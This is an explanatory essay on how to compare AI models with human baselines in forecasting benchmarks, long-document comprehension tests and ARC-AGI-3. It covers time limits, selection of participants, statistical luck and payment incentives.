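Tests on past events are quicker, but the answer can leak into a model's search results. Also, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out, researchers who didn't collect good human forecasts at the time can't go back for them. That paper's system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that leaks affected an estimated 1.65% of the system's search results. Even a few leaks could matter, because the lead is only 0.003.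 One leaked answer in 100 questions would account for all of it if the leak turned a score of 0.30 into zero.

It is harder to give people and models the same information, because a betting market's current price is a good forecast. In the first ForecastBench results, the best models could see the price on market questions. The top model scored 0.122, and the best model without the price scored 0.136. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the human participants also had access to the price. One superforecaster explained a forecast by simply agreeing with the market's 36%.

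Dominus calculated how well a forecaster would score by simply copying the market price. ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. On market questions, the organizers' own test models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. In August 2026, the superforecasters had a score of 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. These two came closest to showing a real advantage over the market, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 entries clearly beat it and 442 clearly did worse.

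Forecasters can therefore earn most of a respectable score on market questions by copying the market price. Withholding the price from both people and models would test their independent judgment, but people can look it up. Publishing the score for copying the price alongside the other scores is more practical, and it also shows how much people and models each add to the market's forecast.

### Where models stand in late 2026

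Models have overtaken the public baseline on ForecastBench, where the public median fell from second place to 22nd within about a year of the first results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests failed to detect a difference, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecaster median are equally accurate.

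The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the latest models answered none of the same questions. The organizers therefore adjust each score for question difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the Brier score of the market price. On the 57 market questions resolved so far, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, an advantage of 0.017. That advantage didn't change between April and August 2026, but Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because newer questions were harder and the index is scaled to the whole pool. Comparing an April index for people with an August index for a model would therefore give the wrong gap.

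*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, objects to comparing improving machines with a two-year-old snapshot of people who worked "largely alone". Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point about the date is sound. Its complaint about working alone is only partly right, since participants could confer in the second half of the nine days. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the company's basic projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in ForecastBench. A larger, better-organized team might well have scored higher, so the result supports parity with this group, not with the best that people can do. The organizers have announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

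Metaculus avoids the problem by having Pros and bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Pros beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In the individual rankings for summer 2026, Pros still took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

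Bots do better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) counted five AI systems among the top ten in August, including the leader. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged in November that specialized systems equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. This assessment fits the team results and the Cup better than it fits the individual ranking of the Pros.

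| Human reference | AI side | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public median | Best model in 2024 | Level (0.121 and 0.122) | Karger and colleagues |
| Public median | Leading models about a year later | Models ahead; public 22nd | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecaster median from 2024 | Best systems in July 2026 | No clear difference | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Team of ten Pros | Team of the ten best bots, summer 2026 | Pros 0.26 points ahead; no clear difference | Wilson |
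| Individual Pros | Individual bots, summer 2026 | Pros in the first four places | Wilson |
| Entrants in the Metaculus Cup | AI entrants, August 2026 | AI in five of the top ten places | de Neufville |

### Comparing confidence as well as accuracy

You can't tell from an average score whether people or models use probabilities better. In the spring tournament, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, yet the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. That could happen if the Pros were usually a little surer of the right answer and occasionally much too sure of a wrong one, or if the bots sometimes found news that the Pros had missed.

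The Financial Times compared stated probabilities more directly in July 2026, testing an AI system, the market and superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability before the September 2025 meeting, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed did cut rates, so if the market was at 92% and the AI at 88%, their log losses were 0.12 and 0.18 bits, and the superforecasters' was zero.

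Good Judgment credits the superforecasters' judgment and says they have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The single meeting is poor evidence for that, because a person who says 100% about everything would have got the same perfect score. The AI also wrote in its explanations that it relied heavily on market-based trackers, so its caution may have come largely from market prices. To compare calibration properly, researchers would have to have people and models forecast the same several hundred questions without market prices, then check how often the events each group called 90% likely happened.

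## Testing recall of long documents under a time limit

People find it hard to state probabilities because of the answer format. In tests on long documents, they may only have to choose A, B, C or D, but the amount of text makes the task difficult.

A model answers questions about a document with the whole text still in its context, the input it processes while answering, although developers often call this "recalling" the document. The model's position is therefore closer to that of a person with the document open than that of a person who has put it away, even though the model can still overlook things. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models and found that the length of text they could use effectively was typically shorter than their developers claimed.

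### Four human counterparts of recall

In a closed-book test, participants read the document once and answer questions after the researcher takes it away. This measures memory for the text, so it can support a claim such as "the model retains more of a report than someone who has read it once", but not a claim about comprehension.

In an open-book test without search, participants keep the text and can scroll or turn pages, but can't use a search function. This is probably the closest match to a model that has the text in its context and no other tools. It suits claims about understanding long documents, but it takes the most time.

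An open-book test with search is closer to how people work with documents on a computer, so it suits a claim that a model can replace people at the task, as long as the model can also use its usual tools. But if the answer appears next to a rare name, the question tests little more than whether someone can choose a good search term.

Finally, researchers can give participants only the relevant passages. This measures how well people interpret and combine evidence without having to find it. It can't support a claim about long documents, but comparing it with one of the other conditions shows how many errors come from failing to find the evidence. In *LongSocialBench*, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 18 models that answered questions about complete online discussions. The models averaged 43.9% with the discussion alone and 55.0% when the researchers also told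 them which part held the evidence. Nobody ran the same comparison on people, so it isn't clear whether having to search lowers their scores as much.

Participants' behavior also depends on when they see the question. If they see it before reading, they can skip most of the text, which they would otherwise have to read with equal care throughout. A closed-book test should therefore withhold the questions until the text has been taken away. Otherwise, it will measure how well participants can search for the answers and remember them for a few minutes.

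### Keeping the gist and losing the wording

In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to people and then showed them a sentence that was either identical to one they had heard or slightly different. If the passage said that a man sent a letter to Galileo, the altered sentence might say that Galileo sent the letter to him, or it might keep the meaning and only rearrange the words. When tested immediately after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables, about half a minute of speech, they still noticed most changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of wording.

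Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, explains such results by supposing that people store the exact words and the gist separately and forget the words faster. But people remember the wording of jokes and personal remarks better than that of neutral statements, and they can learn a poem by heart.

A closed-book score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose participants correctly answer 85% of questions about the plot but only 35% of questions about exact figures and phrases. They score 60% if the test is split evenly between the two kinds, and 80% if nine in ten questions are about the plot. The experiments with repeated passages showed that models have no comparable weakness in recalling exact wording, so a test with many verbatim questions will favor them. Researchers should report scores for the two kinds of question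 separately and accept paraphrases unless the claim is about exact wording.

### Reading arithmetic

Adults read English nonfiction silently at about 240 words a minute, according to psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies. At that speed, a person reads about 3,600 words in 15 minutes.

In *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), participants could give up on a question after 15 minutes. Nobody could have read even the shortest document by then, because the minimum length was 8,192 words, which would take 34 minutes to read. Half of the documents have more than about 54,000 words, which would take at least three and three-quarter hours. The researchers encouraged participants to use search, and the result is best understood as an open-book score with search, for people who had never seen the document before.

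The 24 reviewers held or were studying for degrees at leading universities. The paper calls them experts, but question writers had instructions to avoid anything that needed much specialist knowledge. The reviewers answered 53.7% of the 503 four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They gave up on 8% of the questions. Counting each of those as a one-in-four guess would raise the human score to 55.7% and halve the 4-point lead of OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time, assuming the model answered every question.

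The average hides large differences between categories:

| Category | Human accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Long dialogue histories | 79% | 8.2 minutes |
| Tables and other structured data | 73% | 6.4 minutes |
| Learning a task from the text | 63% | 8.3 minutes |
| Questions about one document | 55% | 8.9 minutes |
| Computer code | 44% | 6.4 minutes |
| Questions about several documents | 36% | 6.1 minutes |

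Reviewers generally did well when they had something specific to look up. When translating from an unfamiliar language with a 132,000-word vocabulary book, they got 75% right in a median of 5.4 minutes. On questions about several academic papers or textbooks, they got 22% right, slightly worse than guessing. They typically spent only six minutes on those questions, so many apparently settled on a wrong answer well before they were allowed to give up. They were paid a flat 25 yuan per review, so they had little reason to spend longer.

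In *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences such as "The little penguin counted 7 ★" into 24 essay extracts, five to each, and asked which extracts contained a particular number. Two PhD students completed 50 of these tasks and listed exactly the right extracts 92% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 0% for o1. Each task had about 24,000 tokens, or 18,000 words at three-quarters of a word per token, and took the students 124 seconds on average. Reading everything in that time would require a speed of nearly 9,000 words a minute, so the students must have searched for the inserted sentences or scanned for the star, although the paper describes them as noting down each number "while reading".

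The human score is a valid measure of how well people do this task when they can skip irrelevant text, which is a sensible way to do it. It isn't evidence that people remember or understand 24,000 tokens better than a model. GPT-4o had no search function, and a model that can run a simple program would find every matching sentence at once. A fair comparison would give search to both sides or to neither.

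LongSocialBench has a similar problem, because Liu and colleagues report neither a time limit nor reading times for its human baseline. Five graduate students answered the same 150 questions and averaged 72.4%, with individual scores from 70.0% to 74.7%. A typical discussion has 73,000 tokens, about 55,000 words, and takes nearly four hours to read. Even if the questions came from only 30 discussions, each student would have needed about 114 hours to read them all. The average score could therefore reflect careful reading, quick searching or something in between.

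The people who checked the questions did much better than the students, agreeing with the proposed answer 91.4% of the time. They worked from the same material, but they had practiced writing and judging questions of this kind. A model that scored 80% would therefore rank above the students but below the checkers.

### Readers who had enough time

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used passages short enough to read, averaging about 5,000 tokens, or 16 minutes of reading. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers told them to read the whole passage carefully before answering 20 questions about it. The human score was 93.5% on 367 questions from 20 passages.

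The 93.5% figure comes from a majority vote of three readers. If their mistakes were independent, three readers who were each right only 84.5% of the time would reach that score by voting. They probably shared some mistakes, which would put the average reader's accuracy between 84.5% and 93.5%. A model that answers once should be compared with an individual reader, because voting corrects some individual mistakes.

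Novels are too long for this approach, since one of 200,000 tokens takes more than ten hours to read. For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) therefore recruited students, mostly from English literature courses, who already knew the books. The students answered 100 questions about five novels that they had read but hadn't written questions for. They scored 90% when they wrote their own answers, then 97% in a second round with four options to choose from.

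This saved dozens of hours of reading per person, but it makes the score hard to classify. A student who has written an essay on a novel knows it much better than someone who has read it once. The paper's main text also doesn't specify whether students could open the book during the test. More than a fifth of the benchmark's questions concern small details, which readers tend to forget, so 90% would be impressive only if the students answered from memory. They may also have done better in the second round because they had already thought about the questions.

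The comparison was also unfair to some of the models. GPT-4 could take in only 128,000 tokens, so the researchers cut off the ends of longer novels. It scored 47% on written answers and 72% on multiple-choice questions, but for some questions it may never have received the relevant chapter, whereas the people had read the whole book.

### Filters that change the human score

Benchmark builders usually discard questions that are too easy or unclear, and who does the filtering can raise or lower the human score.

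For QuALITY, a separate group tried to answer each question by skimming. They saw the question and its options first, then had 40 seconds to search or skim the passage and 5 more to choose. If most of the five skimmers who tried a question got it wrong, it went into a subset called HARD, which contains half of the questions. People who read the full passage scored 89.1% on HARD and 97.0% on the rest. Because these readers were not the same people as the skimmers, the 89.1% shows that people who read the passage can answer most of the questions that skimmers can't.

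Bai and colleagues used the same reviewers to filter the questions and to set the human baseline. If a reviewer found the right answer within three minutes, the question went back to its writer for revision. This happened to 7% of submissions and removed a correct human answer each time. Restoring those answers would raise the human score to roughly 57%, about the same as o1-preview's, although the model would presumably also score higher with the easier questions included. The benchmark had already removed questions that three smaller models all answered correctly, which lowers model scores.

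The division of LongBench v2 into Easy and Hard questions makes the human scores meaningless within each part. People score 100% on Easy and 25.1% on Hard. According to a footnote to the *LongBench v2* leaderboard, the Easy part contains only questions that people had answered correctly within ten minutes, so nearly all the human failures ended up in Hard. The Hard scores therefore don't show that models are twice as good as people at hard questions, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.1%, more than twice the human figure.

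Pang and colleagues dropped 12% of QuALITY's questions because readers couldn't agree on the answer or found the question unclear. This is reasonable, since a question without a clear answer is useless for testing anyone, but it raises human scores by removing questions on which individual readers would have lost points.

### Giving people only the relevant documents

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated collections of about 100 documents, totaling roughly 100,000 tokens, in which certain facts appear several times. The task is to summarize the facts on one topic and cite every document that contains each fact. A coverage score measures how many of the facts the summary includes, a second score measures the citations, and a joint score combines the two.

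The researchers considered it impractical to have people work through a whole collection, so they gave two experienced annotators only the documents relevant to each topic, about 15,000 tokens. The annotators wrote ten summaries between them. Assuming a reading speed of 200 words a minute, the researchers allowed one hour for reading and another for writing and checking. The annotators could search for words and take breaks.

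The human participants' joint score was 56.1. GPT-4o scored 43.4 when it received only relevant documents, as the participants did, and 11.4 when it received the whole collection. The gap is therefore 13 points under similar conditions. It grows to 45 points with the whole collection, and more than two-thirds of that larger gap comes from giving the model more text.

People's remaining advantage was in citing sources, where the annotators scored 73.9 and Claude 3 Opus scored 50.7, though the model covered more of the facts (81.4 against 74.5). The annotators had explicit instructions to look for further sources once they had found a fact, and two hours to do it.

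### Where current models stand

| Test | Text per task | Time to read it once | What participants had | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 3,900 words | 16 minutes | The passage, no time limit | 93.5% (three people voting) | 55.4% (2021) |
| NovelQA | 150,000 words | 10 hours | A novel they already knew | 90% written, 97% with options | 54% written, 72% with options (2024) |
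| LongBench v2 | 54,000 words | 3¾ hours | Search; could give up after 15 minutes | 53.7% | 57.7% (2024), 68.2% (2026) |
| Summary of a Haystack | 12,000 words | 50 minutes | Relevant documents, search, two hours | 56.1 | 44.6 (2024) |
| Ref-Long | 18,000 words | 75 minutes | About two minutes per task, by choice | 92% | 14% (GPT-4o) |
| LongSocialBench | 55,000 words | Nearly 4 hours | The discussion; time not reported | 72.4% | 63.0% (2026) |

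People outscored models on QuALITY, NovelQA, Summary of a Haystack and Ref-Long, but those models date from 2021 to 2024 and are far behind today's. These results therefore don't show how people compare with current models.

Models have scored well above the human baseline on LongBench v2. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a model description from early 2026, lists 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. These results support the claim that models answer such questions better than educated people who have a few minutes to search an unfamiliar document, but they don't show that models understand the documents better than people who have read them.

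On AA-LCR, another test of reasoning over long documents, the comparison between models and people depends heavily on which human figure is used. Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that individual testers typically answered 40% to 60% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Models do better than the typical tester. By mid-2026, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 had reached 74.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.7% and Claude Fable 5 70.0%. But a question was kept only if at least one tester answered it correctly, so each question is within human ability, though one person might not be able to answer them all.

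On LongSocialBench, the students outscored every model tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best model result, 63.0% on all 1,462 questions, but the students answered only 150. On samples that match the students' mix of questions, the best model result averages about 66%, which narrows the gap from 9 points to 6. The study didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the human lead may already be gone.

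### Speed and accuracy

People usually become more accurate when they take more time, up to a limit. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and a common way to describe it is a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

A(t) = c + (m − c) × (1 − e^(−(t − d)/s))

where A(t) is the accuracy after t minutes, c is the score from guessing, m is the score with unlimited time, d is the time before people do any better than guessing, and s describes how slowly they improve after that.

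Suppose c is 25%, m is 90%, d is 2 minutes and s is 15 minutes. People then score 37% after 5 minutes, 63% after 15 minutes and 89% after 60 minutes. A model that scores 75% is "superhuman" if the deadline is 15 minutes and "subhuman" if it is 30 minutes. People match the model's score at 24 minutes.

A single deadline gives one point on this curve, and very different curves can pass through it. A group that improves quickly (s = 4.3 minutes) but never exceeds 65% also scores 63% after 15 minutes. More time would raise the first group's score by 27 points and the second's by 2. Without a second deadline, researchers can't tell whether people failed because the material was too hard or because they ran out of time.

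QuALITY gives rough accuracy figures for readers with and without a time limit. Skimmers had 40 seconds with the text and earned a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer. Their bonuses averaged $1.03 per ten questions, so they got about half right. Readers without a time limit reached 93.5%. The two groups were different people, and the higher score comes from a vote of three readers, but most of the difference must come from the extra time.

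The cleanest way to measure the curve is to randomly assign questions and participants to several deadlines, such as 5, 15 and 45 minutes and no limit. Participants should know their deadline from the start, because people with 5 minutes search immediately, while people with 45 may read first. With the guessing rate known, the formula has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least three deadlines and checking the fit requires a fourth.

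A cheaper method is to score unfinished work at intervals, which gives many data points from one session. Laban and colleagues scored each annotator's summary every ten minutes and found that it improved quickly for the first 90 minutes and more slowly in the last 30. Most of the gain in citations came from finding more of the right documents, while the share of correct citations stayed near 80% throughout. The early scores probably understate what people could do with a shorter deadline, because someone who expects to have two hours won't hurry to have a good summary ready after one.

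Recording how long each answer took isn't enough to show how extra time affects accuracy. People finish easy questions sooner, so slow answers may be wrong more often even if extra time always helps.

Models have a similar trade-off, because many can use more or less computation to reason before answering. On LongBench v2, o1-preview, which reasons at length, scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o did when answering directly. A model's reasoning setting should be reported with its score, just as the time limit should be reported with the human score. Researchers can also choose a short limit deliberately, as they did when they flashed adversarial images for a fraction of a second, but then any claim based on the results has to mention the limit.

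### Fatigue, sessions and cost

People's attention declines during long sessions, and a higher time limit doesn't solve this. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Searching a long document for a rare detail is more varied, but it also demands steady attention for little reward. If every participant gets the documents in the same order, the last ones will look harder than they are. Researchers can randomize the order and compare accuracy early and late in each session.

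Splitting an open-book test into sessions of about an hour does little harm, since participants only need a few minutes to find their place again. Splitting a closed-book test changes what it measures, because participants must remember what they read in earlier sessions. A document of 54,000 words takes four such sessions, so at one session a day, participants read the opening pages three days before the questions begin. All participants should therefore follow the same schedule, with a fixed interval between the last session and the test, and the same rule about taking notes. Reporting accuracy by the answer's position in the document also helps. Wang and colleagues did this for models and found that accuracy fell when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens. For people, lower scores on the early chapters would suggest forgetting.

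Reading time is the main expense. The documents in LongBench v2 average 104,000 words, so having one person read the document for each of the 503 questions would take about 3,600 hours. At the $25 an hour that Laban and colleagues paid, the reading would cost about $91,000. The whole benchmark cost 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, so the 15-minute rule is understandable. *LongBench Pro* saves money by having models draft questions for experts to check, but this doesn't shorten the reading for participants in a human baseline.

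Asking several questions about each document helps much more. QuALITY participants earned an average of $14.63 for reading a passage and answering 20 questions, so three readers for each of 20 passages would cost about $880. For longer documents, a researcher can test everyone under a short limit and give a random tenth of the questions to people with time to read everything. For LongBench v2, that would take about 360 hours and cost $9,000. The comparison would show how much of the human shortfall comes from the time limit.

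## Recruiting and paying participants

Researchers can recruit rated players for a chess baseline and doctors for a baseline on medical questions. There are no ratings for guessing tokens or searching 100,000-word documents, so researchers have to decide whose results will represent human performance.

### Choosing people when nobody is an expert

Researchers can recruit many crowd workers quickly, and crowd workers vary more in age and education than students do. But they work unsupervised, and many quit when a task gets tedious, as most did in the letter-betting game. Their cost depends on the website. In a 2023 comparison by Benjamin Douglas and colleagues, each respondent who gave usable answers cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for a task claim about untrained adults if the task is short.

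Students can work in a supervised room and will often tolerate long sessions. But they are younger and more used to tests than most adults, so their scores probably overstate how well adults in general would do.

Insiders, such as the staff and advisers who played the token game, tend to care about the result and keep trying. This makes their results better evidence of what people can do, because low motivation is less likely to explain a failure. But there are few insiders, they may know how language models work, and some may hope for a particular outcome.

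Another option is to recruit people with a related skill. Crossword solvers practise finding words from a few letters, which is close to the letter-guessing game. Editors know which word a careful writer would choose, though web pages have many careless writers. Typists would mainly have an advantage under a tight time limit. Skills often transfer less than one would expect. In a 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a chess master remembered positions from real games much better than a beginner did, but had almost no advantage when the pieces stood at random. It is therefore worth running a pilot before paying for professionals. Twenty people from each group, answering 100 items each, would be enough to notice a gap of about five percentage points in the token game. (How long to let such people prepare is a question of training.)

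A representative sample is the best basis for a claim about people in general. It costs more, and it includes people who find the task confusing or dull, so a low average could reflect confusion or boredom as well as lack of ability.

### A representative sample and a percentile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit their proposed representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and improve with schooling. This argument is weaker for unnatural tasks, which no school teaches. Fixing the population in advance still prevents researchers from choosing whichever group makes the model look best.

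Each AI system gets a percentile within this sample for each of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability. They considered requiring the system to match the top scorer, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum score is hard to quantify.

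Measuring a model's percentile requires a long test as well as a large sample. Suppose everyone has a true accuracy of 30% and a model is better than all of them, at 35%. If each person answers only 50 items, luck spreads their scores so widely that the model outscores just 78% of them. With 500 items each, it outscores 99%. Short tests pull a model's percentile toward the middle. High percentiles also depend on very few people, since only five people in a sample of 500 are above the 99th.

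### ARC-AGI-3's human reference

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how many actions they need. Almost nobody practises this kind of task, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, had to build a human baseline from scratch.

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes tests of 486 members of the public at a testing center in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants and states that nobody mentioned AI testing to them. The foundation didn't select participants for skill or balance the sample demographically, so they represent people who live near San Francisco, have time for a weekday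 session and want to earn money this way.

Supervision did solve the problem of prior practice. The claim is about people playing a game for the first time. The foundation had earlier collected data from players on its website, but decided not to use those data for scoring because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

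The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. This rule is lenient because even if each person had only a 10% chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would do so 26% of the time. The published results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, list 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) ended with the game solved. Similarly, the foundation had checked that every task in the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, was solvable, but the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks in one of its test sets.

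Which player sets the standard matters even more than who took part. A model's score on a level is the human action count divided by the model's, squared. At first, the human count was the second-best player's. In April 2026, the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level, partly because a lucky early choice in one game could decide who came near the top. If the second-best player needed 40 actions and the median player 50, a model that also needed 50 would score 64% by the old standard and 100% by the new one.

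People who never complete a level don't count toward the standard for that level. The standard for later levels, which carry more weight in the score, therefore comes from fewer and probably stronger players. In the game sp80, only 2 of 12 people finished, so the standard for its last level comes from one of those two.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the headline comparison of 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers chose the measure to produce the result. The critic objects that the foundation never reports how well the average person scores, and puts that score at roughly 40% to 80%, a guess read off the published charts. The objection to the headline is fair. The 100% counts games that someone can finish, while the figure for AI measures efficiency, and an ordinary participant would fall well short of 100% on efficiency. But even a human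 average of 40% would have been far above the models of March 2026, so the gap was real.

By September, comparison with a demanding human reference had made the models' success more convincing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The post's summary calls that reference "the median tested human", but the reference excludes people who got stuck, so the summary understates the result.

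The model's working conditions also affect the comparison. ARC Prize's *Results* list a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this with an adapter that carries its reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, it scored 70.3%. The human reference was the same for both scores. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter arguably brings the model's conditions closer to theirs, while the standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now sensibly publishes both scores.

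### The luckiest of 38 people

Many claims compare a model with the "best human" in a study. Some of what makes that person the best is luck. Suppose 38 people play the token game, all with a true accuracy of exactly 30%, and each answers 50 items. The standard deviation of one person's score is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The highest of 38 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest person should therefore score about 30 + 2.1 × 6.5, or 44%, without being any better than the others. More participants make the problem worse, and more items per person make it smaller:

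| Items per person | Best of 10 people | Best of 38 people | Best of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| 200 | 35% | 37% | 38% |
| 500 | 33% | 34% | 35% |

The remedy is to select people on one set of items and test them on another. In the example, the winner's expected score on new items is 30% again. If people differ in true accuracy, the winner keeps part of the lead. With a standard deviation of 5 points in true accuracy, the top scorer would get about 48% on the first 50 items and about 37% on the next set. The report should give only the second score. It is better to retest the top five people than only the top one, and to report their average, because picking the winner of the second round would again select partly for luck.

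Researchers can select strong performers on one set of questions and test them on another, as the work on superforecasters shows. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues picked the top 2% of participants after the first year of a forecasting tournament, and this group kept its lead on new questions in later years. Its members also began working in teams with one another after they were selected, which probably helped. By contrast, when the letter study kept only its best 1,000 sessions, it used the same sentences to select people and to score them.

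ARC-AGI-3 does not rely on a single winner, but its technical report also tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. This helps show how quickly a level can be learned, but it would be much too strict as a human baseline because it describes an imaginary player who matches the best result on every level.

### More people or more items

With a fixed budget, testing more people means fewer items for each. If every person gets different items, the standard error of the group average, which measures how far it typically lands from the true value, is:

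standard error = √[(V + W/n) / P]

Here P is the number of people, n the number of items each answers, V the variance in true ability between people, and W the variance of a single answer around that person's ability. More items reduce only the second part, so after a while extra items from the same person add little. If recruiting and instructing someone costs R and each item costs C, the most efficient number of items is:

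n = √[(R/C) × (W/V)]

In the token game, a spread of 5 points between people makes V 0.0025 and W about 0.2075. If recruitment costs $10 per person and each guess costs 25 cents, the best choice is about 58 guesses per person. A budget of $2,000 then pays for 81 people and gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. At 500 guesses each, the same budget pays for only 14 people, and the standard error rises to 1.4 points even though the total number of guesses rises from about 4,700 to 7,000. At 10 guesses each, it pays for 160 people, but the standard error is still 1.2 points because most of the budget goes to recruitment.

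This calculation assumes that participants see different items. If all 81 people guess the same 58 tokens, the result depends heavily on whether those tokens happen to be easy. If difficulty varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for web text in general rises from 0.9 to about 4 points, and recruiting more people can't reduce it much. It is therefore usually better to spread people over many items, with enough overlap to measure how much they disagree on the same item. A shared set makes sense when the claim concerns only those items, or when researchers want to rank individuals fairly.

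The best balance between the number of participants and the number of items each one completes also depends on the claim. Estimating an average takes many people with a moderate number of items each, while finding exceptional ability takes long tests for the most promising candidates. Estimating a percentile takes many people and many items per person, which makes the DeepMind proposal expensive.

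### When money improves performance

Higher pay doesn't reliably produce better answers. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that paying for performance most commonly left average performance unchanged, although scores often varied less. Money tended to help on tasks where effort improves results, such as memory tests and dull clerical work. It did little when people lacked the necessary knowledge or method, and in some tasks it lowered their performance.

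A bonus should raise human scores more in the document tests than in the token game, because effort helps people find a detail in a long document but doesn't help them guess a rare surname. This is a guess based on other tasks.

Small bonuses can lower performance. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 students a 50-question test after paying each 60 shekels for coming. Students without a bonus averaged 28 correct answers. A bonus of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer lowered the average to 23, while one shekel raised it to about 35. Three shekels brought no further improvement. One explanation is that students without a bonus tried hard because effort seemed to be part of the deal, whereas those offered a tiny bonus concluded that their effort was worth little.

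Motivation can also distort a comparison between groups. In a 2019 study, Gneezy, John List and colleagues gave students in the United States and Shanghai a 25-question maths test. Just before it started, they gave some of the students $25 and told them they would lose a dollar for each question they didn't answer correctly. The students had no time to study, yet the Americans' scores rose substantially, while scores in Shanghai hardly changed. The unpaid test had therefore understated what the Americans could do. A human baseline from unmotivated participants also understates what people can do, and a model's score isn't affected in the same way.

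Flat pay is simple and fair to people who find the task hard, but it rewards finishing quickly, as it did for the reviewers in LongBench v2. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to keep looking, as long as it doesn't steer them toward something else. (When answers are probabilities, the bonus has to follow a proper scoring rule.)

Paying a bonus for each task solved can encourage participants to skip hard tasks. ARC-AGI-3 gave participants 90 minutes and paid them $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed through the games and dropped the hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded these sessions and attributed the behavior to a misunderstanding of the payment, but skipping hard games may have been the best way to earn money. Some participants who stayed in the data may have done the same less obviously, since the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes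 when people had about 20. Giving everyone a fixed set of games and a fixed time for each would have removed the reason to skip.

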